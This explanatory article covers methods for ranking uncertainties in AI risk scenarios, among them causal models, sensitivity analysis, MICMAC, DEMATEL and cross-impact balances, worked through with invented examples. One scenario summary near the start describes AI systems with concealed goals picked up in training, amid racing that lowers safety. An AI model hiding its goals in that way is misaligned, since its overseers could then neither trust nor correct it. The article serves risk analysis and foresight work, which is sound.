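# Which uncertainties drive AI risk scenarios, and how to rank them

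## What it means for an uncertainty to matter

An AI risk scenario describes how the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) might unfold, focusing on what could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Every such scenario depends on open questions, such as how quickly the technology will improve, whether developers can keep control of it, and what companies and governments will do. Researchers and civil servants have tried to identify which questions matter most, partly because nobody can study them all with equal care and partly because different answers call for different policies. They borrow methods from foresight, statistics, risk analysis and forecasting, whose practitioners do not all mean the same thing by "important".

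*AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) describes scenarios as structured, evidence-informed narratives about a range of plausible futures. They are not predictions, and the report does not estimate how likely any of its five is. In its Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028 and security measures contain most harms. In Take-Off, leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, the United States and China race each other, safety becomes a lower priority, and the systems have concealed goals they picked up in training.

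AI risk scenarios differ in how they answer a handful of uncertainties. An uncertainty is a question about the future that nobody can yet answer and whose answer could affect the outcome at stake, such as loss of human control over AI systems by a given date. One uncertainty is the pace of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes plausible paths to 2030 that range from a plateau near current capabilities to dramatic acceleration. Another is alignment, or whether developers can make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Racing concerns how far developers or states neglect safety to get ahead of rivals. Concentration concerns how many developers share the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, sorted the five scenarios in *The future of AI* by concentration and speed of progress. Governance covers laws, treaties and outside oversight. Autonomy concerns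 how much people let deployed systems do without asking permission.

### Variables, links, and seeing versus setting

To rank uncertainties, analysts turn each one into a variable with two or more possible states. For example, "racing" becomes a variable once they define its states, such as "leading developers cut safety testing to release before their rivals" and "they do not".

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. In an invented example, developers race in 40 of 100 equally likely futures, and 10 of those 40 end in loss of control. Of the 60 futures without a race, 3 end in loss of control. The probability of loss of control is therefore 25% (10/40) given a race, 5% (3/60) given no race, and 13% across all 100 futures.

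A directed link is an arrow from one variable to another. In *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arrow means that the first variable directly causes the second, without acting through any other variable in the set. Whether a link is direct therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes. An arrow may run straight from racing to loss of control, but once the analyst adds "amount of safety testing", it may run through testing instead, even though nothing in the world has changed. For example, when the Government Office for Science updated its scenarios, it separated labour displacement from the variable "adoption", which raised the number of uncertainties from five to six. Doubt about which variables and links belong in a model is called structural uncertainty, and estimating the model's numbers more carefully does not remove it.

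An indirect effect works through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, measures the direct effect of one event on another by holding all the intermediate variables constant. Direct and indirect effects can oppose each other. A 2019 paper with the same main title describes a contraceptive that directly raises the risk of thrombosis but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. Concentration of AI developers could work similarly. Having fewer developers might reduce racing, but it might also leave fewer outsiders able to spot a dangerous system. Both effects could be strong and the total effect close to zero.

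The distinction between observing a variable and setting it causes the most trouble in practice. *Causal Models* gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency without knowing it. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, but bananas have no effect on migraines. In this example, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when Cheryl eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days, so observing whether she eats one helps predict a migraine. But if someone makes her eat a banana, or takes it away, the probability is 0.26 either way, because the banana then carries no information about her potassium. Pearl writes setting a variable as do(X), so P(Y | X) is the probability of Y after observing X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y after setting X.

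The same gap may exist in the racing example. Loss of control is five times as likely in futures with a race, but preventing the race would not necessarily reduce the risk from 25% to 5%. An international crisis might drive developers to race and also lead armies to hand over decisions to AI systems. Stopping the race would then leave part of the danger in place.

### Four senses of "important"

A variable can be important because it has many links to others. The pace of progress affects jobs, military planning, racing and how much time regulators have, so it is likely to sit near the middle of any diagram of AI futures. Analysts can count these links in the diagram, or ask experts to score how strongly each variable affects every other in a table called an influence matrix.

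An uncertainty can also matter because it accounts for much of the doubt about the outcome. This is the usual subject of sensitivity analysis, which *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) describes as apportioning the uncertainty in a model's output to the uncertainties in its inputs. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) frames the task as a bet on which input, once fixed at its true value, would most reduce the variance of the output. The difficulty of alignment could be that input even if it is a technical fact that nobody can change.

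Policymakers often want to know how much the outcome would change if someone changed the variable. Observed associations between the two can be used to estimate this only under causal assumptions.

Finally, an uncertainty can matter because the answer would change what one should do. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 20% forecast of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would shift that probability. Even an answer that shifts the probability may not change the choice. If a government would require outside testing of advanced models whether the risk of losing control were 25% or 5%, then learning whether developers will race has no value for that choice, even if the answer moves the risk from one figure to the other. Decision theorists use the term "information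 value" for the expected gain from learning an answer before making a choice.

An uncertainty can matter in four ways, and a different uncertainty may rank first in each. The pace of progress may be connected to the most other variables, while the difficulty of alignment may account for most of the doubt about loss of control. A limit on AI autonomy may lower the risk most if someone imposed it. Whether a rival state would honour a treaty may be the only question whose answer would change what a government does next.

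An uncertainty is pivotal if resolving it would change the outcome, or the best decision, more than resolving others would. A variable with many links to other variables may be pivotal, but that requires separate evidence, because the definition doesn't depend on the number of links.

Statisticians have also struggled to define importance. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, calls it "not well-defined" and compares two ways of dividing a regression model's fit among its inputs. One method can credit an input that has no direct effect, since it may act through another input, while the second method gives it no credit. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) distinguishes three meanings: changing the input changes the real outcome, removing the input makes predictions worse, or changing the input changes the prediction. These can differ, since an algorithm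 may rely heavily on an input that has no causal effect on the outcome.

Hamby (1994) writes in *A Review of Techniques for Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Environmental Models* that more than a dozen techniques would each give a slightly different ranking, but that the exact order matters less than which parameters consistently appear near the top. This is reasonable advice when the techniques all measure how a model's inputs affect its output. It is less useful when one ranking is based on counting links and another on comparing decisions, because there is no reason to expect the same uncertainties to be at the top of both.

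### Strength and remaining doubt

A variable's contribution to the uncertainty in an outcome depends on how strongly it affects that outcome and how uncertain its own state still is. Hamby calls a parameter "sensitive" if it has a significant influence on the result, and "important" if it also contributes substantially to the uncertainty in the result. A sensitive parameter is not important in this sense if modellers know its value precisely. One of the measures in Hamby's review multiplies a parameter's uncertainty by its sensitivity.

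In the invented racing example, learning whether developers race would move the 13% risk estimate up 12 points to 25% with probability 0.4, or down 8 points to 5% with probability 0.6. The average movement is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.6 points. If a race were instead 99% certain, the overall risk would be 24.8%, and learning the answer would move it by only 0.4 points on average. Racing would still be as strong a cause as before, since the gap between 25% and 5% would not have changed. Yet learning the state of a weaker variable, with a gap of 8 points between two equally likely states, would move the estimate by 4 points, ten times as much.

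Stopping the race, by contrast, becomes more valuable as the race becomes more likely. If the race causes the whole gap in risk, preventing one that had a 40% chance of happening cuts the risk from 13% to 5%, while preventing an almost certain one cuts it from 24.8% to 5%. So a list of the questions most worth researching can omit the factor that would be most valuable to change.

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, observed that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of a disease, studies that compare the sick with the healthy will miss that cause and find only markers of susceptibility. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. Comparing scenarios can miss a shared cause in the same way. Even at the lowest capability score used by the Government Office for Science, AI systems in 2030 are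 substantially more capable than those of 2026. Comparing its five scenarios with one another therefore cannot reveal any harm that comes from this shared minimum of progress.

It is hard to judge how uncertain a variable still is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) separates randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces, and argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk. Lohn splits an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. If one expert's shares are 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and another's are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, both views correspond to a probability of 0.25. The second expert has almost no evidence either way, and one good study might change that expert's view a lot. A ranking method that uses only the probability will treat the two experts alike.

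### Important for which outcome, by when, and to whom

A variable is important only in relation to a particular outcome, so the ranking of variables can change when the outcome does. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Full automation requires deployment across the economy as well as capability, so how fast businesses adopt new technology strongly affects its date and has much less effect on the earlier one.

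Which uncertainties matter also depends on the time horizon. In the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario, slow progress coincides with contained harms up to 2030. In the outlook to 2040, however, a slowdown could make it more likely that a later breakthrough surprises institutions and that China overtakes the United States. An analyst who ranked uncertainties by their effects up to 2030 would have no reason to consider either possibility.

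Whether a variable is an uncertainty or a choice depends on who is deciding. The Government Office for Science deliberately left UK government policy out of its scenarios so that departments could use them to test policies. This suits a British minister, who can choose among policies, but a developer planning for the same years would have to treat UK policy as an uncertainty. The office acknowledges that the exclusion limits the scenarios, because public trust could prove one of the most important factors in adoption, particularly if it led to significant government intervention, which they don't cover. The decision also depends on values. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may reach different conclusions because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

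### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on which AI uncertainties matter comes in several forms, and each suits some senses of importance better than others. Expert matrices record how strongly specialists think each variable affects the others, which is most useful for judging connection. Scenario studies report which uncertainties a group of people judged both influential and unresolved. Quantified risk models assign numbers to variables and links so that analysts can change an input and see how the computed risk changes, though the result applies to the real world only as far as the model does. Forecasters estimate how probable an outcome would be if some other question resolved one way or the other. Unless they are asked specifically about an intervention, their estimates apply when a variable is observed to take a value, not when someone sets it. Researchers also test the ranking methods themselves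 by simulating systems in which they know every variable's true effect, then checking whether a method identifies the variables with strong effects.

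## How influence and dependence scores are computed

An influence matrix contains experts' judgements about pairs of variables. MICMAC and DEMATEL, two methods from the early 1970s, turn these judgements into a ranking of individual variables by adding up rows and columns and tracing influence through intermediate variables. The two methods can produce different rankings from the same matrix, and small choices in the arithmetic can change which variable comes first.

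MICMAC, which abbreviates the French for "cross-impact matrix, multiplication applied to a classification", grew out of French planning for nuclear energy. In *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système*, Duperrin and Godet (1973) asked which factors might bend the development curves that forecasters expected for the end of the century. They complained that economic forecasts usually relied on a few quantitative variables, while the processes they had to study involved many qualitative ones. In *MICMAC in Prospective and Foresight Studies*, Balouli (2026) counted 921 English-language journal articles on MICMAC analysis between 2016 and 2025. The yearly number rose from 26 to 197.

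### From a list of variables to a chart

*Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, is the fullest description of the method by its developers. A group of experts first lists every variable that characterises the system, normally no more than 80, and agrees on a definition of each. The group then fills in a square table row by row, asking whether each row variable acts directly on each column variable. It enters 1 for a weak influence, 2 for an average one and 3 for a strong one, and leaves the cell empty if there is no direct influence. With 70 variables, this means almost 5,000 questions. In the developers' experience, a satisfactory table has entries in about 20% of its cells.

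The experts have to record only direct influences because the calculation adds the indirect ones later. If they record that chips affect racing when they mean that chips improve AI capability and capability encourages racing, the calculation will count that route twice. Arcade and colleagues also warn against recording an influence between two variables that move together only because a third acts on both.

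Here is an invented example with four variables: the supply of advanced chips, the capability of leading AI systems, racing between developers, and regulation.

| Acts on: | Chips | Capability | Racing | Regulation | Influence (row total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | – | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Capability | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Racing | 0 | 2 | – | 0 | 2 |
| Regulation | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| **Dependence (column total)** | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

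Analysts plot each variable on a chart with dependence on the horizontal axis and influence on the vertical axis. Lines at the average score, 2.75 here, divide the chart into quadrants, and each of the four variables falls in a different one.

Chips are in the upper left, with high influence and low dependence. Arcade and colleagues call these "determinant" variables and consider them the most crucial because much of the system depends on them. Many describe the outside environment, which the people in the system generally cannot control. Capability is a "relay" variable in the upper right, where both scores are high. Racing is in the lower right and is a "result" variable, which mostly responds to others. Regulation is in the lower left among the "autonomous" variables, which seem to have little effect on how the system develops.

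A single weak score can determine a variable's quadrant. If the experts decided that regulation has no direct effect on racing, racing's dependence would fall from 3 to 2 and the average would fall to 2.5. Racing would then also count as autonomous.

The overall pattern of points is also conventionally used to judge how stable the system is. If the points lie close to the two axes in an L shape, Arcade and colleagues regard the system as fairly stable, because one can predict how it will respond to a change in the determinant variables. If the points spread along the diagonal, the system is harder to predict.

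### Why relay variables count as strategic

Determinant variables drive the system, but the method's designers give relay variables a special role. Acting on a relay variable affects other variables, and those effects can feed back to amplify or cancel the original action. In the example, a government that slowed capability might calm the race, which would slow capability further. But it might also reduce the pressure for regulation, which could let capability recover. Arcade and colleagues call relay variables near the diagonal "stakes". They expect powerful actors to fight over them and describe them as potential fracture points. Relay variables that are somewhat more dependent than influential can serve as targets for deliberate policy.

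Some analysts turn this idea into a single score by multiplying influence by dependence. Capability then scores 24, and chips score 0 because nothing in the matrix acts on them.

A variable can score high on both axes without producing a boomerang effect, because it might receive strong influences from one set of variables and pass them to an entirely different set, with no route back. An analyst has to follow the arrows to find out whether the variable is part of a feedback loop. "Unstable" here describes how the system may react when someone changes the variable, not how much experts know about the variable's present or future state.

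### Counting indirect paths

Row totals leave out any influence that passes through an intermediate variable. Chips act directly only on capability, but capability acts on two other variables. MICMAC accounts for these indirect routes by multiplying the matrix by itself. If the matrix A contains only zeros and ones, each cell of A² gives the number of two-step paths from the row variable to the column variable, each cell of A³ gives the number of three-step paths, and so on. If the matrix contains grades, each path contributes the product of the grades along it.

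The path from chips through capability to racing therefore counts for 3 × 2 = 6, and so does the path from chips through capability to regulation, giving chips a two-step total of 12. Capability's two-step paths go to racing and back (4), through regulation to racing (2), and to regulation and back (2), for a total of 8. Chips now rank higher, although capability had the higher direct score.

| Power of the matrix | Chips | Capability | Leader |
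|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 3 | 4 | Capability |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | Chips |
| 3 | 24 | 28 | Capability |
| 4 | 84 | 64 | Chips |
| 5 | 192 | 200 | Capability |
| 6 | 600 | 496 | Chips |
| 7 | 1488 | 1456 | Chips |

Chips stay first at every higher power. According to Arcade and colleagues, rankings generally become stable once paths of four or five steps are included, and their software does not go beyond the ninth power. In this example, an analyst who stopped at the fifth power would report the wrong final leader. Adding together the totals for all path lengths puts chips permanently ahead slightly sooner, from length four (123 to 104).

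Counting indirect paths can also change the ranking of variables in a large matrix. Arcade and colleagues give the example of a study of an African country that used 65 variables. Economic management capacity came first in both the direct and the indirect ranking. In the indirect ranking, the nature and quality of state intervention rose from eighth to second and the results of development aid from tenth to third, while rapid urbanisation fell from second to seventh. Only one of the top five variables stayed in the top five, but nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten.

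### What the ranking converges to

The final ranking can be found without computing endless powers. A variable's total at the next power is the sum of its direct scores, each multiplied by the current total of the variable being acted on. Chips act only on capability, with a score of 3, so their total at power 7 is three times capability's total at power 6 (3 × 496 = 1488).

Suppose that after many steps all the totals grow by the same factor, λ, at each step. If r is the list of totals, then Ar = λr, so r is an eigenvector of the matrix A and λ is its eigenvalue. QuantEcon's *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem* explains that for a square matrix without negative entries, the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value controls how the matrix's high powers behave.

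In the example, the condition gives four equations:

- λ × chips = 3 × capability
- λ × capability = 2 × racing + 2 × regulation
- λ × racing = 2 × capability
- λ × regulation = racing + capability

Combining the last three gives λ³ = 6λ + 4. The solutions are 1 + √3 (about 2.73), −2 and 1 − √3 (about −0.73). The largest in absolute value is 2.73. If we set capability's score to 1, the corresponding eigenvector gives chips 3/2.73 = 1.10, racing 0.73 and regulation 0.63. Chips therefore score about 10% higher than capability.

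The lead alternates at first because of the solution −2, whose contribution changes sign at every power and pushes chips and capability in opposite directions. But this contribution only doubles in size each time, while the leading part grows by a factor of 2.73, so the swings shrink relative to the leading part.

Chips rank above capability in the long run because their single score of 3 is larger than 2.73. If the experts had used 2.5 as the number for "strong", capability would have ranked higher, even though the order of the influences from weak to strong would have been the same. The grades are labels for strengths that nobody has measured, but the calculation treats a 3 as three times a 1.

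A final ranking may not exist. Without the weak link from regulation to racing, capability leads chips by 4 to 3 at the first power, chips lead by 12 to 6 at the second, capability leads by 24 to 18 at the third, and chips lead by 72 to 36 at the fourth. The lead alternates forever because every remaining loop has two steps. If a matrix has no loops, the totals drop to zero once the power exceeds the number of steps in the longest path.

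Settanni, Heijungs and Srai (2022), in *Where have all the equations gone?*, point out that MICMAC assumes a stable ranking without proving that one exists. Jodlbauer, Tripathi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of cross impact matrices*, also find that some matrices have no stable state and that more direct links make instability less likely. They advise managers with an unstable matrix to add links, on the assumption that the original was incomplete. This advice is risky because needing a stable ranking is not evidence that a link exists. A missing link is worth adding if experts believe it exists.

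### How DEMATEL shrinks long paths

DEMATEL stands for Decision Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory, a project at the Battelle Memorial Institute in Geneva. According to *Good News for DEMATEL Users* (Ginda, 2020), Emilio Fontela and André Gabus used the method to study 48 world problems, including the arms race, inflation and malnutrition. They collected 32 complete matrices from ministers, trade union leaders, scientists and other influential people, 27 of whom came from developed countries. Respondents scored direct influences from 0 to 4 and could reconsider after seeing what their answers implied. Fontela and Gabus then averaged the matrices. Others have since applied the method to generative AI.

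The calculation has three steps. First, divide every score by the largest row total to get a new matrix, N. In the example the largest row total is 4, so chips' influence on capability becomes 0.75 and capability's influence on racing becomes 0.5. Second, add up the influence along paths of every length:

T = N + N² + N³ + … = N(I − N)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means matrix inversion. The formula is the matrix version of the sum of a geometric series. The last step is to total each row and column of T. "Prominence" is the row total plus the column total, and "relation" is the row total minus the column total.

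Rounded to two decimal places, the results for the example are:

| Variable | Row total | Column total | Prominence | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.83 | +2.83 |
| Capability | 2.78 | 3.67 | 6.44 | −0.89 |
| Racing | 1.89 | 3.17 | 5.06 | −1.28 |
| Regulation | 1.67 | 2.33 | 4.00 | −0.67 |

Ginda describes prominence as a variable's overall significance, and relation as showing whether it is mainly a cause (positive) or an effect (negative). Chips are the strongest cause in this table but have the lowest prominence. Prominence counts being affected as much as affecting others, so a variable that is affected by all the others but affects none of them could rank as the most "significant". The row totals are therefore a better place to start when deciding where to intervene.

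DEMATEL differs from MICMAC mainly in giving long paths less weight. The path from chips through capability to racing has a weight of 6 in MICMAC but 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 in DEMATEL, which divides by 4 again for each extra step. Paths of one or two steps supply more than half of chips' row total in DEMATEL. In MICMAC, the totals eventually grow by a factor of 2.73 with each extra step, so the longest paths included in the calculation contribute the most.

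DEMATEL's treatment is more plausible because most people would expect an influence to weaken as it passes through a chain. But the largest row total determines how fast it weakens, and nobody has observed that rate. A common variant divides by the largest row or column total, whichever is greater. In the example, that means dividing by 6 instead of 4, so influence weakens faster along long paths and capability overtakes chips in total influence, 1.11 to 1.06.

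The infinite sum converges only if all eigenvalues of N are below 1 in absolute value. In the example, the largest is 2.73/4, or 0.68. Dividing by the largest row total usually keeps them all below 1, but it fails, for instance, when two variables act only on each other and with equal strength.

### One family of methods, often loosely applied

Settanni and colleagues show that MICMAC, DEMATEL and interpretive structural modelling (ISM) belong to one mathematical family. MICMAC uses a single high power of the matrix. ISM sums a limited number of powers and reduces each entry to a one or a zero, which records whether one variable can reach another through any chain of links. DEMATEL sums infinitely many powers, so it works only if the powers of its scaled matrix shrink towards zero, whereas MICMAC cannot produce a ranking if the powers of its matrix reach zero. Settanni and colleagues recommend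 checking the eigenvalues to predict how the powers will behave.

They also found that early work on MICMAC did not make clear whether to multiply the graded scores or a simpler matrix of zeros and ones. The choice changes the ranking in the four-variable example. With every link set to 1, capability and regulation tie for first place at every power, while chips fall from first to joint last. Arcade and colleagues argue that the strength of links matters less than the structure of the network, particularly in complicated networks. This matrix is too small to test that claim fairly, but it shows that we shouldn't assume the claim is true.

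Published applications often skip these questions. Settanni and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of supply chain risk that used methods from this family. Only half disclosed any equations, and only one correctly referred to the original MICMAC algorithm. In studies that combined MICMAC with ISM, "MICMAC" often meant just the four-quadrant chart. Balouli found that 53% of the 921 articles paired MICMAC with ISM alone, and only 8.5% used MICMAC by itself. A published "MICMAC ranking" may therefore be based only on how many variables each variable can reach, without raising a matrix to a power. In the example, that count would put chips first and leave the other three tied.

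### How much rankings change in practice

The four-variable example was chosen to be awkward, so it cannot show how often indirect paths change a ranking. In *Analyzing Cross-impact Matrices for Managerial Decision-making Problems with the DEMATEL Approach*, Tripathi, Bachmann and colleagues tested about 600,000 random matrices with 20 to 100 variables. They ranked the variables by influence multiplied by dependence and by influence divided by dependence, and compared the rankings based on direct scores with those based on DEMATEL's total matrix.

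The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, reached about 0.99 on both measures. Its lowest values were 0.62 on one measure and 0.66 on the other, both in matrices with fewer than 35 entries. Rankings generally agreed less in sparse matrices, perhaps because each variable has few direct links, so indirect links can more easily change its rank.

Tripathi and colleagues also checked whether variables switched between being mainly influential and mainly dependent. When they drew the boundary where influence equals dependence, more than half of the matrices with 5% to 25% of their cells filled contained at least one switch. That range includes the 20% that Arcade and colleagues consider satisfactory. But on average only about 2.5% of the variables in a matrix switched, even where the effect was greatest. When they left a neutral zone around the boundary, at least 80% of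 matrices had no switches, and with the widest zone almost no matrices had any. Most of the variables that switched were evidently already close to the boundary.

Results from random matrices may not apply to the matrices that experts produce, which can have clusters and a few heavily connected variables. Tripathi and colleagues call for case studies. Their results support comparing the direct and total rankings, and inspecting the paths responsible when the two differ greatly. The results cannot show which ranking is more accurate, because a random matrix describes no real system. *Analytical comparison of cross impact steady state, DEMATEL, and page rank* (Jodlbauer and Tripathi, 2023) reports that the methods for including indirect influence also produce notably different rankings from one another.

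### What the scores leave out

MICMAC and standard DEMATEL scores have no sign, so regulation's influence on racing scores 1 whether regulation slows the race or makes developers hurry before the rules take effect. Restraining and accelerating loops add to a variable's total in the same way, and two strong effects that cancel each other out still produce a high total. Cross-impact balances, a related method, distinguishes influences that promote a state from those that hinder it.

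MICMAC's developers deliberately omitted signs and time delays. Arcade and colleagues say that models including them "never proved of real interest" for this purpose. The information is hard to get, especially for qualitative factors, and the number of assumptions becomes unmanageable beyond about 20 variables. They add that such models are better for tracing flows through a fixed network than for showing how the network itself might change. These are good practical reasons for a simpler first pass over 70 variables, but a policymaker still cannot tell from the resulting score whether to push a variable up or down.

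The scores also don't include probabilities, so they don't measure how uncertain a variable is. Racing would have the same influence score whether experts thought a race was 40% or 99% likely.

The rankings also don't measure influence on any particular outcome. A variable's influence score covers its effects on the whole list of variables, so it depends on what the group chose to list. For example, a group that split regulation into four laws could raise capability's row total by scoring its influence on each one.

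Suppose the group adds the outcome, "loss of control", as a fifth variable that others act on but that acts on nothing itself. MICMAC's limiting ranking of the other four stays the same, whatever scores the experts enter for their effects on loss of control, because paths that reach it end there and don't contribute to the growth of longer paths. Racing would rank third among the four whether it was the only direct cause of loss of control or had no effect on it. With DEMATEL, an analyst can read the loss-of-control column of the total matrix to see how strongly each variable acts on that outcome, directly and indirectly. Prominence and relation don't show this because they add all the columns together.

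### The case for using the method anyway

Defenders of MICMAC can reply that it is a tool for discussion, and that much of this criticism wrongly treats it as a measuring instrument. Arcade and colleagues describe structural analysis as a way to link ideas. Its long list of questions makes a group consider relationships it would probably have overlooked, and the shared definitions help specialists from different fields understand one another. They estimate that about 80% of the results confirm what the group already thought. They see most of the added value in the other 20%, which participants find counterintuitive and should examine and criticise.

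The developers acknowledge that the results depend heavily on who takes part and can be biased if one specialism dominates. The group can also agree and still be wrong. A full exercise can take three to six months, including two or three days to fill in a matrix of about 70 variables. Arcade and colleagues recommend no more than 12 participants so that everyone can join the discussion.

This is a persuasive defence of the workshop but a weaker one of the ranking. Arcade and colleagues count the 80% as a kind of validation, but we would expect a calculation based on the group's own scores to agree with the group's earlier views. The surprising results could be real insights, or they could come from the arithmetic, as when chips and capability swap places because of a different divisor.

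The defence also depends on the experts having held a discussion. Settanni and colleagues agree that people benefit from taking part as well as from the finished model, but found that survey-like approaches are now more common than facilitated group learning. Fewer than half of the 50 studies they reviewed specified how the researchers had obtained the experts' judgements about influence. When experts fill in their matrices separately and never discuss the result, the exercise is only as useful as the ranking it produces.

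## How cross-impact analysis finds the states that decide a scenario

Cross-impact analysis estimates how particular events and states change the likelihood or plausibility of one another. It can record whether an intense race makes an international agreement more or less likely, while an influence matrix can record only that racing affects regulation. Some versions use probabilities, while others use scores to look for combinations of states that support one another. Either way, an analyst can fix one state, repeat the calculation and see how much of the scenario changes.

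### Simulating events that affect one another

Cross-impact analysis grew out of Future, a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) describes how the game worked. Each card named an uncertain event and gave its initial probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed.

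Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968. According to the Millennium Project's *Futures Research Methodology*, they expressed the influences as coefficients from −10 to +10. The program took the events in random order, decided by chance whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the events affected. It repeated this process many times. An analyst can change the probability of one event, run such a program again and compare the results. The best way to bring about the event a planner wants may be to invest in another event two or three steps away from it.

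Experts' probabilities can contradict one another without anyone noticing. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a race between AI developers at 40% and the chance of an agreement to limit AI at 50%. The panel also puts the chance of a race at 10% with an agreement and 50% without one. The last three numbers imply a 30% overall chance of a race (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50%), not 40%, so no probability distribution fits all four. The simulation still produces a figure of about 35%, because a race occurs in 40% of the plays that decide the race first and in 30% of the plays that decide the agreement first. The panel never gave that figure, and it depends on the random ordering.

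Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out conditions that a set of probabilities must meet. They also gave bounds on the chance of several events happening together. These bounds could replace the simulation.

How a program adjusts probabilities can affect which event ranks first. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (2011) compares repeated simulation with a method based on difference equations, and reports that the ranking of events by impact may depend on which is used. The simulation's results were closer to the decision-makers' own view of the world, but that doesn't make its ranking more accurate.

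### From cross-impacts to bounds on risk

A more cautious approach is to work out which levels of risk the judgements rule out. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, define the cross-impact between events A and B as P(A | B) / P(A), which is how many times more likely A becomes once we know that B occurs. In the earlier invented example of 100 futures, loss of control had a probability of 13% overall and 25% given a race, so the multiplier is 25/13, or about 1.9. The multiplier is the same in the other direction. A race occurs in 40% of all futures and in 77% of those that end in loss of control (10 of 13), and 77/40 is also about 1.9. This symmetry means the multiplier can't show which event causes the other, or whether either does.

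Experts can give a range for each probability and multiplier. Each range rules out some joint distributions, or ways of dividing 100% among the possible scenarios. A program then searches the remaining distributions for the highest and lowest risk. The analyst can call the system safe if the highest risk is tolerable, and unsafe if even the lowest is intolerable. Otherwise, the analyst needs more information.

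Suppose a catastrophe requires both a race and low safety investment, and each has a 40% chance. Without information about how the two are related, they could occur together in 0% to 40% of futures. If experts put the multiplier between 0.9 and 1.1, the range narrows to between 14.4% and 17.6%.

Salo and colleagues illustrated the method with a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, using nine uncertain factors and 1,152 scenarios. They computed an upper bound on the probability that the radiation dose to people would exceed a safety threshold. The bound was 0.576 when they used only the ranges for the separate factors. Adding the cross-impacts between factors that an existing model linked lowered it only to 0.571. Also adding the judgement that six of the factors were almost independent of one another lowered it to 0.427. The figures are not an assessment of the real site, but they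 suggest that the absence of a link can be the most informative judgement. Experts who fill in a matrix may give little thought to the cells they leave empty.

These bounds exist only if the judgements are compatible. Roponen and Salo instead look for the distribution that comes closest to fitting judgements that may conflict. In their example about electricity on a fictional island, plausible-looking estimates for nuclear and renewable power produce probabilities that add up to 1.014. But with 11 factors of three outcomes each, experts can estimate only 495 multipliers for 177,147 scenarios, so many distributions can fit equally well. The one the program returns then depends partly on where its search starts.

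### Scores and consistent scenarios

Cross-impact balances, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in a 2006 paper, do not use probabilities. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2009) explains that experts score how strongly each state of one variable promotes or restricts each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. The scores for one state's effects on all the states of another variable should preferably add up to zero, because anything that favours one state of a variable counts against the others.

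Here is an invented example with three variables: racing between developers, investment in safety, and an international agreement.

| Acts on: | Racing intense | Racing calm | Investment low | Investment high | Agreement no | Agreement yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing intense | – | – | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Racing calm | – | – | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Investment low | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
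| Investment high | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement no | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Agreement yes | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

A scenario contains one state of each variable. To test it, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state receives from the states in the scenario:

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the scenario's state for variable i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score that this state gives to state l of variable j. The totals for all the states of one variable form its impact balance. A scenario is consistent if, for every variable, the state in the scenario has the highest total or ties for it.

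The scenario "intense, high, no" is inconsistent because it fails on investment. Having no agreement gives intense racing +1 and calm racing −1, so racing passes. Intense racing gives "no agreement" +2, so agreement also passes. But intense racing gives low investment +2 and high investment −2, so high investment fails. Only two of the eight scenarios pass on all three variables: "intense, low, no" and "calm, high, yes".

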